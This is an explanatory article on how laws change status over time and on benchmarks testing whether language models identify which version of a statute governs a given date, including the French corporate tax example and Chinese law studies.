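# Evaluating AI agents on which laws are in force, and when

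## How a rule's legal status changes over time

A rule's legal status is its standing on a given date. The rule may be a draft, an adopted text that is not yet binding, a rule in force, or a repealed rule that courts still apply to old cases. Companies and public offices now put legal questions to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies, and some let these programs do parts of the legal work. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether the programs can tell these statuses apart and find the rule that governs on a particular date. Understanding the tests requires some knowledge of law, nearly all of which concerns how laws apply over time.

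### From draft to repeal

A rule usually starts as a proposal from a government, a member of parliament or an agency, and it isn't binding at that stage. A company may prepare for the proposed rule or lobby against it, but the company can't claim a tax credit that exists only in a bill, and no court will fine it for breaking a prohibition that is still under debate.

A statute can be part of the legal system before anyone has to follow it. *Validity versus Applicability* (Carpentier, 2018) explains that a French statute joins the legal system when it is signed, before the public can read it. Under article 1 of the French Civil Code, people must follow the statute from the day after its publication in the official gazette, unless it names another date. Lawyers call the interval between publication and that date *vacatio legis*, and it can last for years. The French parliament passed a new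 Penal Code in 1992, and courts began to apply it on 1 March 1994.

Between a law's adoption and the date it starts to apply, people may mostly do whatever the old law allowed. If parliament bans vaping in public places today with effect from next year (Carpentier's example), people may vape in public until then. New permissions are delayed too, which is easier to overlook. In July 2008 France amended its constitution to create a referendum that members of parliament and voters can initiate, but the amendment became applicable only on 1 January 2015, so nobody could lawfully have started such a referendum in 2010. Even before a statute applies, the French government must issue the decrees it needs within a reasonable time, and people can sue the state if it fails to. Parliament can also repeal the statute before it has applied to anyone.

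European Union acts often give separate dates for entry into force and for application. *Detecting Transitional Provisions in EU Legislation with Hybrid AI for Better Regulation* (Vagnoni and Palmirani, 2025) quotes a typical clause, under which a regulation enters into force the day after publication and applies from 1 January 2020, except for one article that applies from 1 February 2020. The EU's AI Act staggers its obligations in the same way. Sometimes an act gives no calendar date, as with a 2019 regulation whose start depended on when Union law would cease to apply to the United Kingdom.

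French lawyers often use "enter into force" for the moment when courts must start using a rule. Here, however, a rule is *in force* on a date if it belongs to the valid law on that date, and *applicable* to a case if officials must use it to decide that case.

Once a rule applies, the legislature will probably amend it, changing the article's wording but keeping its number. *Legal Knowledge Graph Foundations, Part I* (De Martim, 2025) separates the law as a lasting work from its successive dated wordings, and lawyers need the same separation. Each wording between two amendments is a *version*, with a start date and an end date. Many governments also publish a *consolidated text*, which merges all the amendments so far into one readable document, often for information only. Someone who opens it today normally sees today's version, whatever year their question concerns.

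### Repeal, annulment and rules that courts switch off

Repeal ends a rule for the future, while annulment, at least as a starting point, removes it as though it had never existed. *Changing Legal Systems*, by Governatori and Rotolo, distinguishes the two by what happens to the effects a rule has already had. Suppose a company paid a fee in 2023 under some regulation. If the ministry repeals the regulation in 2025, the state keeps the fee because it was due when the company paid it. If a court annuls the regulation with effect from the start, the payment loses its legal basis and the company may have a claim to its money. The paper adds that the distinction isn't always sharp, since some repeals also cancel some past effects.

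The constitutional courts of France and Germany can remove a statute from the legal system, in Germany sometimes retroactively, but the US Supreme Court can only stop officials from applying it. The text stays in the code until Congress acts. For example, in *United States v. Windsor* (2013) the Court struck down the part of the 1996 Defense of Marriage Act that defined marriage, for federal purposes, as the union of a man and a woman. The words remained in the US Code until Congress replaced them in December 2022.

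If the Supreme Court had reversed itself in, say, 2016, the old definition would have taken effect again without a new vote in Congress. In France, parliament would have had to pass the law again, and might not have had the votes. Indian lawyers say a statute is in "eclipse" when a court has struck it down but a constitutional amendment could still revive it. Between 2013 and 2022, a person or machine reading that section could not tell from its wording that officials were barred from applying it.

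### Three dates, and which one counts

A legal question involves up to three dates, which can be many years apart: the day somebody asks it, the day the facts happened, and the day a court or authority decides. The date of the facts, meaning the date of whatever event the rule treats as decisive, usually determines which law applies, although most people asking casually assume that the day of asking does. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, gives the traditional maxim *tempus regit actum*, meaning that the law in force at the time of an act governs it. A repealed rule therefore still applies to whatever happened while it was in force. The version that applies to the facts of a particular case is the *governing version*.

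The maxim rests on the principle of non-retroactivity. People can follow only the rules that exist when they act, and they could not rely on those rules if a legislature could change the consequences afterwards. The principle is strictest in criminal law, where nobody commits a crime by doing something that was lawful at the time.

The best-known exception also comes from criminal law, where many systems give the accused the benefit if the legislature softens the law after the offence. Palmirani, Ognibene and Cervone's *Legal Rules, Text and Ontologies Over Time* works through a case with facts in 2005, a new law in 2010 and a judgment in 2012. The judge has to compare the rules from before the facts with those that came after and choose the more favourable for the accused. The date of the decision matters here because a judge ruling in 2009 would have had no 2010 law to compare.

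Outside criminal law, a legislature may sometimes make a law retroactive. Bae explains that German and Korean constitutional doctrine distinguishes two kinds of retroactivity. Genuine retroactivity changes the consequences of facts that are already complete. Non-genuine retroactivity applies a new rule to a situation that began under the old one and is still going on, such as a lease or a tax year. In non-genuine cases, the Korean Constitutional Court weighs people's reliance on the old rule against the public purpose of the change.

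Legislatures often settle such conflicts in advance with a *transitional provision*, a clause that specifies which cases stay under the old rule and for how long. Vagnoni and Palmirani break these clauses into four parts: the provisions affected, the action (for instance "shall apply"), the date, and any conditions or exceptions. One familiar kind, the "grandfather clause", keeps existing permit holders under the old conditions. A Korean decree used another kind to let certain companies keep their small-firm status until March 2018. These clauses usually sit among the closing articles of the amending act, so a reader who checks only the amended article can easily miss them and apply the new rule to a case that the legislature left under the old one.

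### In force without being applicable, and the reverse

Legal philosophers have worked for decades on the gap between a rule being valid law and courts being able to apply it. Carpentier condenses the standard view into two claims about what he calls a norm's membership in a legal system. The first is that membership isn't enough to make a norm applicable. For example, the new French Penal Code was valid law in 1993, but courts couldn't apply it yet. The second is that a norm can be applicable without membership. A repealed rule can govern old facts, and a French judge may have to apply foreign law because French rules on cross-border disputes require it.

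The philosopher Eugenio Bulygin explained that whether officials must use a norm depends on other norms, called norms of applicability. Examples are the principle against retroactive crimes and the section of a statute that sets the statute's starting date. So anyone who wants to know whether a rule governs a case needs both the rule and a second rule about when to use it, which may well be in a different document.

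José Juan Moreso and Pablo Navarro drew a further distinction that is useful for testing AI agents. A norm is *internally* applicable to a case if the case fits the norm's description, and *externally* applicable if officials have a duty to apply it. A taxpayer who asks an adviser "is this deduction applicable to me?" usually means the internal question. A company's 2018 profit fits the description in today's tax rule, but today's rate is the wrong rate for that profit. A program that just matches facts to wording answers only the internal question. *Applicability of Legal Norms* argues that validity together with internal applicability is neither necessary nor sufficient for officials to have a duty to apply a norm.

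Kenneth Himma, whom Carpentier quotes at length, doubts that the distinction is useful. He holds that a norm officials may not enforce has lost what made it law, even if its text stays on the books. Carpentier takes this objection seriously, because a statute that binds nobody until next year seems to give nobody a reason to do anything this year. He replies by pointing to the practical differences above, the government's duty to prepare decrees and the struck-down statute that can revive without a vote. This reply seems clearly strong enough for anyone who has to give advice. A firm about to sign a three-year contract needs to know what rule starts next January and that it hasn't started yet.

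### How many clocks a rule needs

Computer scientists who wanted databases and reasoning programs to handle these changes had to decide how many dates to attach to each rule. In *Time Model for Managing the Dynamic of Normative System*, Palmirani and Brighi (2006) aimed for an information system that could produce the law in force automatically. Mandreoli, Tiberio and Bergonzini used four time dimensions for a database of legal texts: publication, validity, efficacy, and transaction time, which is when the system stored the record.

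Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision*, distinguish a different set of four times, and Italy's 2018 budget law shows why a single date is not enough. The first is when a norm comes into existence, which for this law was 23 December 2017. The second is when it is in force, which was from 1 January 2018. The third is when it produces effects, which can be later still, as one paragraph of the law became applicable only on 1 January 2019. The fourth is the time for which its conclusions hold, which can start before the law is in force, as another paragraph had tax effects for cases from December 2017. Tamargo and colleagues thus separate being in force from merely existing in the system, a finer division than the philosophers' pair.

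Retroactivity causes the real difficulty. If the legislature changes the rule for last year, a database with one timeline must either overwrite its record of last year's law or ignore the change. Governatori and Rotolo solve this with two timelines. They represent a legal system as a series of snapshots LS(t₁), LS(t₂), and so on, one for each state of the law. Every snapshot contains a complete timeline of its own, past and future included. A retroactive law leaves the old snapshots alone and produces a new one in which the past looks different. In their notation a rule *r* is a function

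r : T → (T → Rule)

where T is the set of dates. The first date picks the snapshot, the second picks a moment on the timeline inside it, and the result is the content of the rule. In their toy tax law, a top rate of 50% is in force from 1 January, and on 15 February the legislature cuts it to 30%. An employee who files on 20 January faces 50%, and one with the same income who files after 15 February faces 30%. The decisive event in this invented law is the filing. A real tax may well hang on something else.

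The same idea gives a compact way to write legal status:

S(r, t, f, j) = (standing, applicable?)

The function's inputs are *r*, a version of a rule; *t*, the date from which one looks at the law (the day of the question or of the decision); *f*, the date of the facts; and *j*, the jurisdiction. The first output is the version's standing, which is draft, adopted, in force, suspended, repealed or annulled. The second is a yes or no on whether an official in *j*, deciding on date *t*, must use *r* for facts of date *f*. The function needs both outputs because a repealed version can still be applicable.

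### A worked example: the French corporate tax rate

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026), a study of French tax law, opens with the question of what the standard rate of corporate income tax was in 2018. The correct answer is 33⅓%, but the current rate is 25%. The rate is set in article 219 of the French tax code, which has kept its article number through every change.

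The finance law of 30 December 2017 set the full schedule for cutting the French corporate tax rate to 25%. The French tax administration, the Direction générale des finances publiques, set out the steps in a notice of August 2018, *IS* (2018) (*impôt sur les sociétés*, corporate tax). Two laws, passed in July and December 2019, then slowed the cut for the biggest companies, as the administration's revised guidance, *IS* (2020), records. The resulting rates were as follows.

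| Financial year opened in | Turnover under €250 million | Turnover of €250 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33⅓% | 33⅓% |
| 2019 | 31% | 33⅓% |
| 2020 | 28% | 31% |
| 2021 | 26.5% | 27.5% |
| 2022 and later | 25% | 25% |

(A 28% rate covered the first €500,000 of profit in 2018 and 2019, and in 2020 too for the biggest companies. The table gives the standard rate above that slice.)

If a company asks in December 2026 about its 2018 financial year, the function returns "repealed, applicable" for the 33⅓% version and "in force, not applicable" for the 25% version. If the company ends up in a dispute and a court rules in 2028, the 33⅓% version still applies, because the date of the facts controls. Here that date is the day the financial year opens. A company whose year ran from July 2018 to June 2019 therefore owed 33⅓% on its profits above the first slice for the whole period, including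 the months in 2019.

The 25% rate also shows that a rule can become law years before it takes effect. *Taux normal*, a table of past rates by the Institut des politiques publiques (IPP), a French research institute, lists the rate as published on 31 December 2017 and effective from 1 January 2022, so no company could use it for the first four years.

The largest companies show why the function needs *t* as well as *f*. For a company with turnover above €250 million and a financial year that opened on 1 January 2019, the correct rate in March 2019 was 31%. After parliament changed the schedule, the correct rate for that same year was 33⅓%. Both answers concern the same article and the same facts, so an adviser who learned the law in March and never checked again would have applied the wrong rate.

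A language model is in much the position of that adviser. In the research on legal status, a *model* nearly always means a large language model, whose knowledge comes from the text used to train it. Its *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which that text contains little or nothing, so a model with a cutoff of March 2019 could not know about the later change unless somebody supplied it. Cymbler and colleagues expect a model trained through 2025 to make a different mistake on the 2018 question and answer 25%, because recent law dominates its training text. (Article 219 is their illustration. Their scored questions deliberately turn on less-memorised articles.)

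In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, a search program finds passages in a document collection and passes them to the model before it answers. This helps with this question only if the collection contains the 2018 version and the search can distinguish it from near-identical passages. An *agent* is a model that plans steps, calls tools and acts on what they return. For example, the software Bae used to run one of the models in November 2026 lets it read files, run commands, search the web and start other agents. An agent chooses its own searches, so the date of the facts affects the answer only if the agent includes that date in the search or checks the results against it.

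## What models remember about statutes and their versions

A model that answers without searching relies on what it learned in training. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts the next word of each text. No step in this process records the dates between which a law applies. Every page that quotes article 219 of the French tax code changes the same parameters, whether the page dates from 2018 and gives 33⅓% or from 2023 and gives 25%. When someone asks for the rate, the model produces the answer that its parameters make most likely. Including a date in the question helps only if enough training pages connected that date with the rate in force then.

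### Why the memory blurs

Many pages quote a law without identifying the version. In *CLAW*, a study of how well models recall Chinese statutes, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that several versions of a law circulate online and that search results easily mix versions from different periods.

Training data also usually covers recent law more heavily than older law, because people write mostly about the law they live under. But if parliament amended a provision shortly before the knowledge cutoff, the data probably contains more about the old text, because people had years to write about it and only a few months to write about the new one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) cites a study that found this pattern in medicine, where models often gave outdated answers because older literature filled their training data.

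Article numbers add to the confusion. Article 219 has had many texts, each correct while it was in force, and a larger revision can move an unchanged text to a new number. A model that has firmly linked a number to one text will then be wrong about at least one version of the law.

A model has no memory of legal changes made after its knowledge cutoff, so its knowledge of the law goes stale. Prior and colleagues give an example from German tenancy law. Until the end of 2024, a tenant's objection to a notice of termination had to be in writing and signed. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. A model that has seen only the old rule will tell a tenant who sent an email in February 2025 that the objection is invalid.

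### Dates, labels and yes/no answers

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, tested how well eight models remember such dates. They used Chinese law and gave the models no search tool. China's Arbitration Law illustrates their three kinds of question about statutes:

- In 485 questions, the model had to give the date on which a named version took effect. For the law's "2009 Amendment" the answer is 27 August 2009.
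- In 452 questions, the model had to name the version in force on a given date. For 2 March 1998 the answer is the law's bare title, because the original version was still in force.
- In 480 questions, the model had to answer yes or no to whether a named version was in force on a given date. For the original law on 25 July 1995 the answer is no. The legislature had adopted it in 1994, but it took effect only in September 1995.

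Li and colleagues ran most models twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once letting the model write out its reasoning at length first. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers without reasoning, then with it.

| Model | Start date of a version | Version in force on a date | In force on a date, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87.84 → 85.77 | 59.51 → 60.62 | 64.17 → 92.92 |
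| GPT-5.4 | 78.56 → 80.62 | 59.96 → 58.63 | 66.88 → 90.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.51 → 85.36 | 45.58 → 57.74 | 60.83 → 90.83 |
| LegalOne-8B | 43.71 → 74.23 | 24.56 → 47.12 | 54.79 → 86.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.95 → 58.95 | 40.04 → 37.39 | 49.17 → 78.85 |

(LegalOne-8B is a small model that its developers trained specially on legal text.)

Without reasoning, the yes/no scores ran from 49% to 67%, not far from the 50% expected from random guessing if the two answers were equally common. Yet Gemini-3-Flash gave the correct start date 88% of the time, so it often failed to combine facts it could recall. To answer yes or no, a model has to recall when the named version began and when the next one replaced it, then compare both dates with the one in the question. Without reasoning, it has to do all of this before its first word, while with reasoning it can write the dates down and compare them.

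The other benchmark results fit this explanation. When a court judgment in the prompt supplied the dates, GPT-5.4 picked the correct number of days between two events 98% of the time, even without reasoning. Yes/no questions can also be answered from a vague memory, since someone who knows only that a law changed "some time in the late 2000s" can still answer correctly about 1998.

Naming the version is harder than giving its start date because the model has to produce the exact label. Start-date questions include the label, and a label like "2009 Amendment" reveals the year. The scores suggest that reasoning can combine things the model remembers but can't recover a label it didn't retain from training, though Li and colleagues didn't test this separately. LegalOne-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained a lot from reasoning on this task, but no model scored above 61%.

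The wrong answers support this interpretation. On average, 85% of the errors in the version-naming task had the right law with the wrong version label. Without reasoning, 60% of GPT-5.4's label errors were missing labels. With reasoning, that share fell to 30%, while the share of invented labels, added where the correct answer was the bare title, rose from 8% to 19%. LegalOne-8B's errors shifted the other way, with invented labels falling from 53% to 18% of label errors and missing labels rising from under 1% to 50%. Reasoning thus changed GPT-5.4's guesses without making more of them right. Qwen3.5-9B got fewer answers right with reasoning, partly because 58 of its 452 answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion.

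The score counts confusing an "amendment" with a "revision" as an error, though a lawyer could probably still find the right text from such an answer. Omitting the label is worse because, under the prompt's instructions, a bare title means the original version, so the answer names a different text. An agent that passes the bare title to a search tool will get whichever version the tool ranks first, often the current one.

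Li and colleagues also used 289 questions about real court cases to test whether models could tell when someone had missed a legal deadline for suing or for exercising a right. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash scored between 69 and 75 out of 100. Without reasoning, Gemini-3-Flash scored higher, at 77 and 83 on the two types of deadline, so reasoning doesn't reliably help when the model must also interpret the facts. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may remember more labels.

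### Reciting one article from one version

Knowing which version was in force is of little use if the model misquotes it. Xu and colleagues tested how well models from early 2025 remember the wording of statutes. They collected all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 dated versions and split them into 64,849 entries, down to single subparagraphs, because Chinese judges cite at that level. In one task, the model received a passage with the law's name and year and had to give its article, paragraph and subparagraph numbers. In the other, it received those numbers and the version date and had to recite the text.

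Of ten models tested on locating passages, Doubao-1.5-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, did best, finding the right article 58.8% of the time. Two DeepSeek models came close, at about 56%, and the next model scored 24%. On average, the models also found the right paragraph in only about a third of the cases where they found the right article. OpenAI's o1 came last, in part because it often declined to answer.

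The models were no better at reciting statutes. On BLEU, which measures shared word sequences and gives 1 for a perfect match, Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 0.451 and GPT-4o scored 0.018. The gap was much smaller on BERTScore, which compares meaning more loosely, at 0.808 against 0.592. GPT-4o gave the gist of many provisions in its own words. That may be good enough for a summary, but it's a poor way to distinguish versions of a law. The old and new German tenancy rules differ in whether the objection must be in "written form" or "text form", and a loose paraphrase can easily lose that difference.

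Xu and colleagues write that even leading GPT models frequently cite repealed or invented provisions. They support this with similarity scores and worked examples but don't report how often it happens. In one example, article 48 of China's 2012 law on entering and leaving the country lets foreigners with permanent residence live and work in China. When asked for that article, DeepSeek-R1 produced a rule about people stranded by natural disasters and equipment failure, which appears in no version of the law.

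Renumbering caused errors even when the models could search the web. Xu and colleagues asked Doubao-1.5-Pro for article 11 of the Administrative Litigation Law as of 27 June 2017. The model correctly worked out that the 2014 revision was still in force, since the next revision took effect four days later. But it then recited article 11 of the original 1989 law, a long list of the cases that courts accept. The 2014 revision had moved that list to article 12, and its article 11 is a single sentence about prosecutors' power to supervise administrative litigation.

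DeepSeek-R1 made a similar mistake with article 82 of the Securities Law as of August 2014. Its reasoning included the date of the page it had found, 1998, but it still used the text because two other pages seemed to match. The provision had been at article 89 since 2005.

DeepSeek-R1 also gave unreliable information about its own limits. One refusal gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023. Another gave it as July 2024 and cited that as the reason it couldn't quote a law from April 2024, three months before the cutoff. An agent that decides whether to search by asking the model what it knows would therefore be relying on unreliable answers.

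Models with better recall tended to produce better legal analysis. Xu and colleagues also had the models analyse 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court had published as guidance, and the ratings of these analyses correlated with paragraph-level recall at 0.70. Doubao-1.5-Pro was an exception, ranking first on recall but seventh of ten on the cases. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) similarly finds that models do well on questions about legal knowledge but struggle to apply it to individual cases.

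Researchers still use recitation tests on newer models, but not always to see whether a model can tell versions of a law apart. *GPBam* (November 2026), a German public-law benchmark, prompts models for the exact wording of a provision in its newest version. A model could do well on that without knowing anything about the older versions.

### Changing what the model remembers

Researchers have tried to update models' outdated memory of statutes since at least 2024, but only with models that are now old and small.

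For *LeKUBE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) had law students invent changes to 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, so that no model could have seen them. They then compared ways of teaching the changes to four Chinese models. One was *fine-tuning*, which means further training, here on the new articles. Another was *model editing*, which tries to change only the parameters that hold a particular fact. They also tried adding text to the prompt without changing the parameters, using either the correct new article or whatever a search program found.

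These are the percentages of correct answers for one of the four models, Baichuan2-13B-Chat:

| Method | Recite the new article | Give its law and number | Apply it to an invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.1 | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.7 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Self-Edit (fine-tuning on the articles plus questions the model wrote about them) | 100 | 0.6 | 46.7 |
| ROME (direct editing of parameters) | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
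| Keyword search, results in the prompt | 7.2 | 87.2 | 45.0 |
| Correct new article in the prompt | 32.2 | 98.9 | 64.4 |

After Self-Edit, the model recited every new article perfectly but almost never identified which law an article came from. It applied the new rules barely better than a model that had never seen them. Wang and colleagues suggest that training teaches the model to get from an article's name to its text, but not from the text back to the name. ROME damaged the model so much that it stopped following instructions. Results varied across the other three models, and fine-tuning ruined one of them, but neither fine-tuning nor editing made any of them much better at applying the law.

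Length is part of the problem. The editing methods were developed on facts a few characters long, such as a name or a place, while an article of the Criminal Law averages 136 Chinese characters. *AnyEdit* (2025) confirms that editing works less well on longer text and proposes splitting it into chunks and editing them one after another. That may fix recitation, which was already the easier part of Wang and colleagues' test.

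Even a perfect edit would be unsuitable for much legal work, because it replaces the old article with the new one. Lawyers need both, since the old version still governs facts that arose before the change. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could identify what had changed, and left the question of which version applies for later research.

Two projects with authors at the Technical University of Munich tried instead to update a model as the law changed without making it forget what it had learned earlier. *ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) studies models that sort legal documents into categories, such as the topics of British and EU legislation or the human rights at issue in a case. With equal amounts of training data, models did better on new documents if the data came from the more recent half of the archive. Training on one period at a time, in chronological order,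 beat ordinary training on three of the six tasks but lost on the other three, where the models fitted too closely to recent documents. Methods that protect older knowledge during training, for instance by mixing in some old documents, corrected most of that problem. These results concern changes in vocabulary and categories, and none of the six tasks required a model to know what an article provided on a given date.

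*LexTempus* (Santosh and Vuong, 2025) moves from sorting documents to writing legal text. It uses GPT-2, a model from 2019, because that model had seen little legal text, so any improvement had to come from the method. GPT-2 stays frozen while a small add-on module learns from decades of judgments from the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights, fed in chronological order. When the text becomes unusually hard to predict, the system takes this as a sign that the law has shifted and starts a new module. For each passage, it blends the modules, giving more weight to those whose training text resembles the passage.

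On the human rights judgments, Santosh and Vuong's system had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) of 2.46, against 3.22 for plain continued training. The best alternative, which kept retraining the whole model on a sample of old judgments, reached 2.45 and wrote paragraphs closer to the court's real ones. Their system came close to that alternative while updating under 1% of the parameters.

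They also present two cases in which their system relied on the newer precedent and the rival on an outdated one. In a case about legal recognition of a transgender person's gender, the system cited the court's 2002 judgment in *Goodwin*, which had changed the law, while the rival cited *Cossey* from 1990. Two chosen examples can't establish how often this happens. The system also blends modules by textual similarity and ignores the date of the facts, so nothing in the design makes it pick the older module for an older case.

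Prior and colleagues call both systems reactive because they adapt only after new law appears in the training stream. Fine-tuning and editing are reactive too, because somebody has to supply the new article first. A model's training data can include a rule that isn't yet in force if the legislature published it before the cutoff, as France did with its 25% rate, but it can't include a change that parliament makes afterwards.

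Developers can narrow this gap by training more often, but a legislature can pass a law on any day and have it take effect the next. A model can use text in its prompt immediately, and in Wang and colleagues' test, models applied the law better with the correct article in the prompt than after any change to their parameters. But the researchers supplied that article, and finding it is the hard part. When a model had to recite a new article, the keyword search put it among its top three results only 52% of the time.

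## Choosing the version that governs a case

Choosing between the old and new text of a rule takes two steps. The first is to find the event in the facts that the law treats as decisive. The second is to apply the rules on temporal effect (non-retroactivity, its exceptions and any transitional provision) to the date of that event. A model that has learned both texts can still get either step wrong.

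### Finding the decisive event

The main test of this skill uses China's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2021 and merged nine older statutes, including the Contract Law and the Succession Law. Courts kept hearing disputes about earlier events for years, so the Supreme People's Court issued rules on which law to use. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law (2021), courts apply the law in force when the legal facts occurred, or the Code if those facts continued after it took effect.

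Suppose a shop and a supplier signed a contract in 2019 and the supplier delivered broken fridges in 2022. A dispute about how they formed the contract would normally fall under the old Contract Law. A dispute about the delivery falls under the Code, because the decisive event is the performance in 2022. Two versions of the law can therefore govern one contract, and a program that always uses the earliest date in the file, or always uses the latest, will get one of these disputes wrong.

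Judges may also apply the Code to events that ended before 2021 if it better protects people's lawful rights, or if the old law had no provision on the point and the Code added one. When the old law still governs the dispute, they may use the Code's more detailed provisions in their reasoning.

### What TALD-Bench measures

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues) introduces TALD-Bench, short for temporal applicable-law determination. The current version of the benchmark has 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, collected from China Judgments Online (an earlier version had 26,000). The court applied the Code in half of these cases and one of the older statutes in the other half.

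Chinese judgments follow a standard structure, so a program could use text patterns to extract the facts, the plaintiff's claims and the laws the court cited. The model is given the facts and the claims and has to name the provisions that apply. The court's citations are the answer key. The default prompt doesn't mention dates or versions of the law, and it opens with "If you encounter the following legal case", which a model could easily treat as a question about a case arising today.

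To score an answer, Huang and colleagues match each part of the Code with the older statute that it replaced, so that contract law, for example, has an old and a new version. The score is then

(laws for which the model and the court name the same version) ÷ (laws that either of them names)

Suppose the court applied the old versions of laws A and B, and the model names new A, old B and new C. The two lists cover three laws in total and agree only on B, so the score is 1/3. Naming both versions of a law counts as an error, so a model gets no credit for hedging.

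Two simple strategies provide baselines for the results. A model that always named the Code would score 0 on old-law cases, and its score on new-law cases would depend on how well it spotted the relevant areas of law. If that score were 0.8, a model with the same skill that chose between versions at random would score about 0.4 on both kinds of case.

Huang and colleagues tested nine models at their highest reasoning settings. They averaged four runs, each with 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases drawn at random. Each model was therefore tested on at most 400 of the almost 26,000 old-law cases, but the standard errors never exceeded 0.03. The sample is large enough to establish a big gap between old-law and new-law scores, though not to rank two models that score 0.08 and 0.09.

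### The bias towards the newer law

The first two columns of scores below come from the default prompt. The next two come from old-law cases with a hint about time added to the instructions. The last column gives the share of a model's default-prompt errors in which it named the Code although the court had applied the older statute.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law, weak hint | Old-law, strong hint | Errors naming the newer law |
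|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 | 0.457 | 69% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 | 0.323 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 | 0.486 | 79% |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.298 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 | 85% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 | 0.435 | 89% |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 | 0.395 | 79% |
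| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 | 89% |

Every model scored at least 0.70 when the Code applied, but none scored above 0.237 on old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did almost exactly what a model that always names the Code would do. Errors are weighted so that each case counts equally, so a model that misses two of the three laws a case requires adds 2/3 of an error. Between 69% and 94% of this weight fell on old-law cases where the model named the Code, so the models mostly found the right area of law but chose the wrong version, a pattern called *newer-law bias*.

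Huang and colleagues later ran the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models with the default prompt, and the gap narrowed but didn't close. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, scoring 0.410 on old-law cases and 0.682 on new-law cases at medium effort, clearly better overall than tossing a coin. Its old-law score fell with more effort, to 0.329 at the maximum setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.28 and 0.32 on old-law cases at every effort setting, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

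### Do the models know the rules and fail to use them?

Huang and colleagues think the models have the knowledge they need but don't apply it. They tested that knowledge with two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first had 50 questions, in which models read a provision and chose which of two statutes it came from. The statutes differ on who can inherit, for example. The Code lets the children of a dead brother or sister inherit in their parent's place, while the old Succession Law gave that right only to descendants of a dead child. Models scored 0.88 to 1.00 on this set. The second had 16 questions about the Supreme People's Court's rules on temporal effect, and every model scored above 0.80.

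In an earlier version of the study, the researchers also had models recite the old articles they had failed to choose. Scores ranged from 0.834 for GPT-5.4 to 0.996 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 1 means every character matches. Chinese models from early 2025 did far worse when Xu and colleagues had them recite statutes, so either models have become better at recalling them or the main civil statutes are unusually easy to recall.

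But neither set of questions covers the whole task. Recognising a text when it is shown is easier than recalling that an old statute bears on a case. The researchers also chose provisions whose content had changed substantially, which makes the versions easier to tell apart. The questions on temporal effect give the decisive fact outright, for instance that the events happened before the Code took effect and that no exception applies. A model facing a real judgment has to work that out from several pages of facts and dates, so it could score high on these questions and still be bad at finding the decisive event.

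The hints are better evidence. The weak hint reminds the model to consider the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity. It contains no rule for choosing a version, yet it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 0.092 to 0.394 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.135 to 0.474, so those models must already have known something about how to choose. The strong hint adds a summary of the Chinese rules, including the exceptions. It helped Qwen3-80B and GLM-4.7 considerably more than the weak hint did, but it added almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly lowered Qwen3-235B's score. This would be expected if those last two models already knew the rules.

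Reasoning mattered a great deal here. Without it, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached only 0.080 with the strong hint and GLM-4.7 only 0.053. Oddly, Qwen3-30B without reasoning had the best old-law score of the main experiment under the default prompt, 0.292, and the strong hint cut it to 0.164. Claude Opus 4.6 did reason but still gained little, scoring between 0.14 and 0.19 with the strong hint at all four effort levels, so the paper's explanation looks weakest for that model.

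A more serious gap in the experiment is that Huang and colleagues tried the hints only on old-law cases. The strong hint specifically asks the model to consider whether the timing calls for the old law, so a model could raise its score by choosing the old law more often in every case, including those where the Code applies. The results for the newer models suggest that this kind of trade-off occurs but explains only part of the improvement. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to medium effort, its old-law score rose from 0.124 to 0.410, while its new-law score fell by much less, from 0.788 to 0.682. Testing the hints on new-law cases would show how far the same is true of the hints' effect.

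The paper's explanation seems partly right. Models do hold knowledge that a one-line reminder can bring out, but even the best score with a reminder, 0.578 for Qwen3-80B in a separate set of runs, is far below the 0.798 that the same model scored on new-law cases. A reminder is easy to add and worth including in any legal agent, but it will not make the agent reliable at choosing the version that governs a case.

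### Does better reasoning make the bias worse?

Switching reasoning on, or turning it up to the top setting, raised the old-law scores of DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B. It lowered the scores of the two smaller Qwen3 models, and reasoning effort made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. These results don't support the conclusion in an earlier version of the paper that models with stronger general reasoning tended to do worse on old-law cases.

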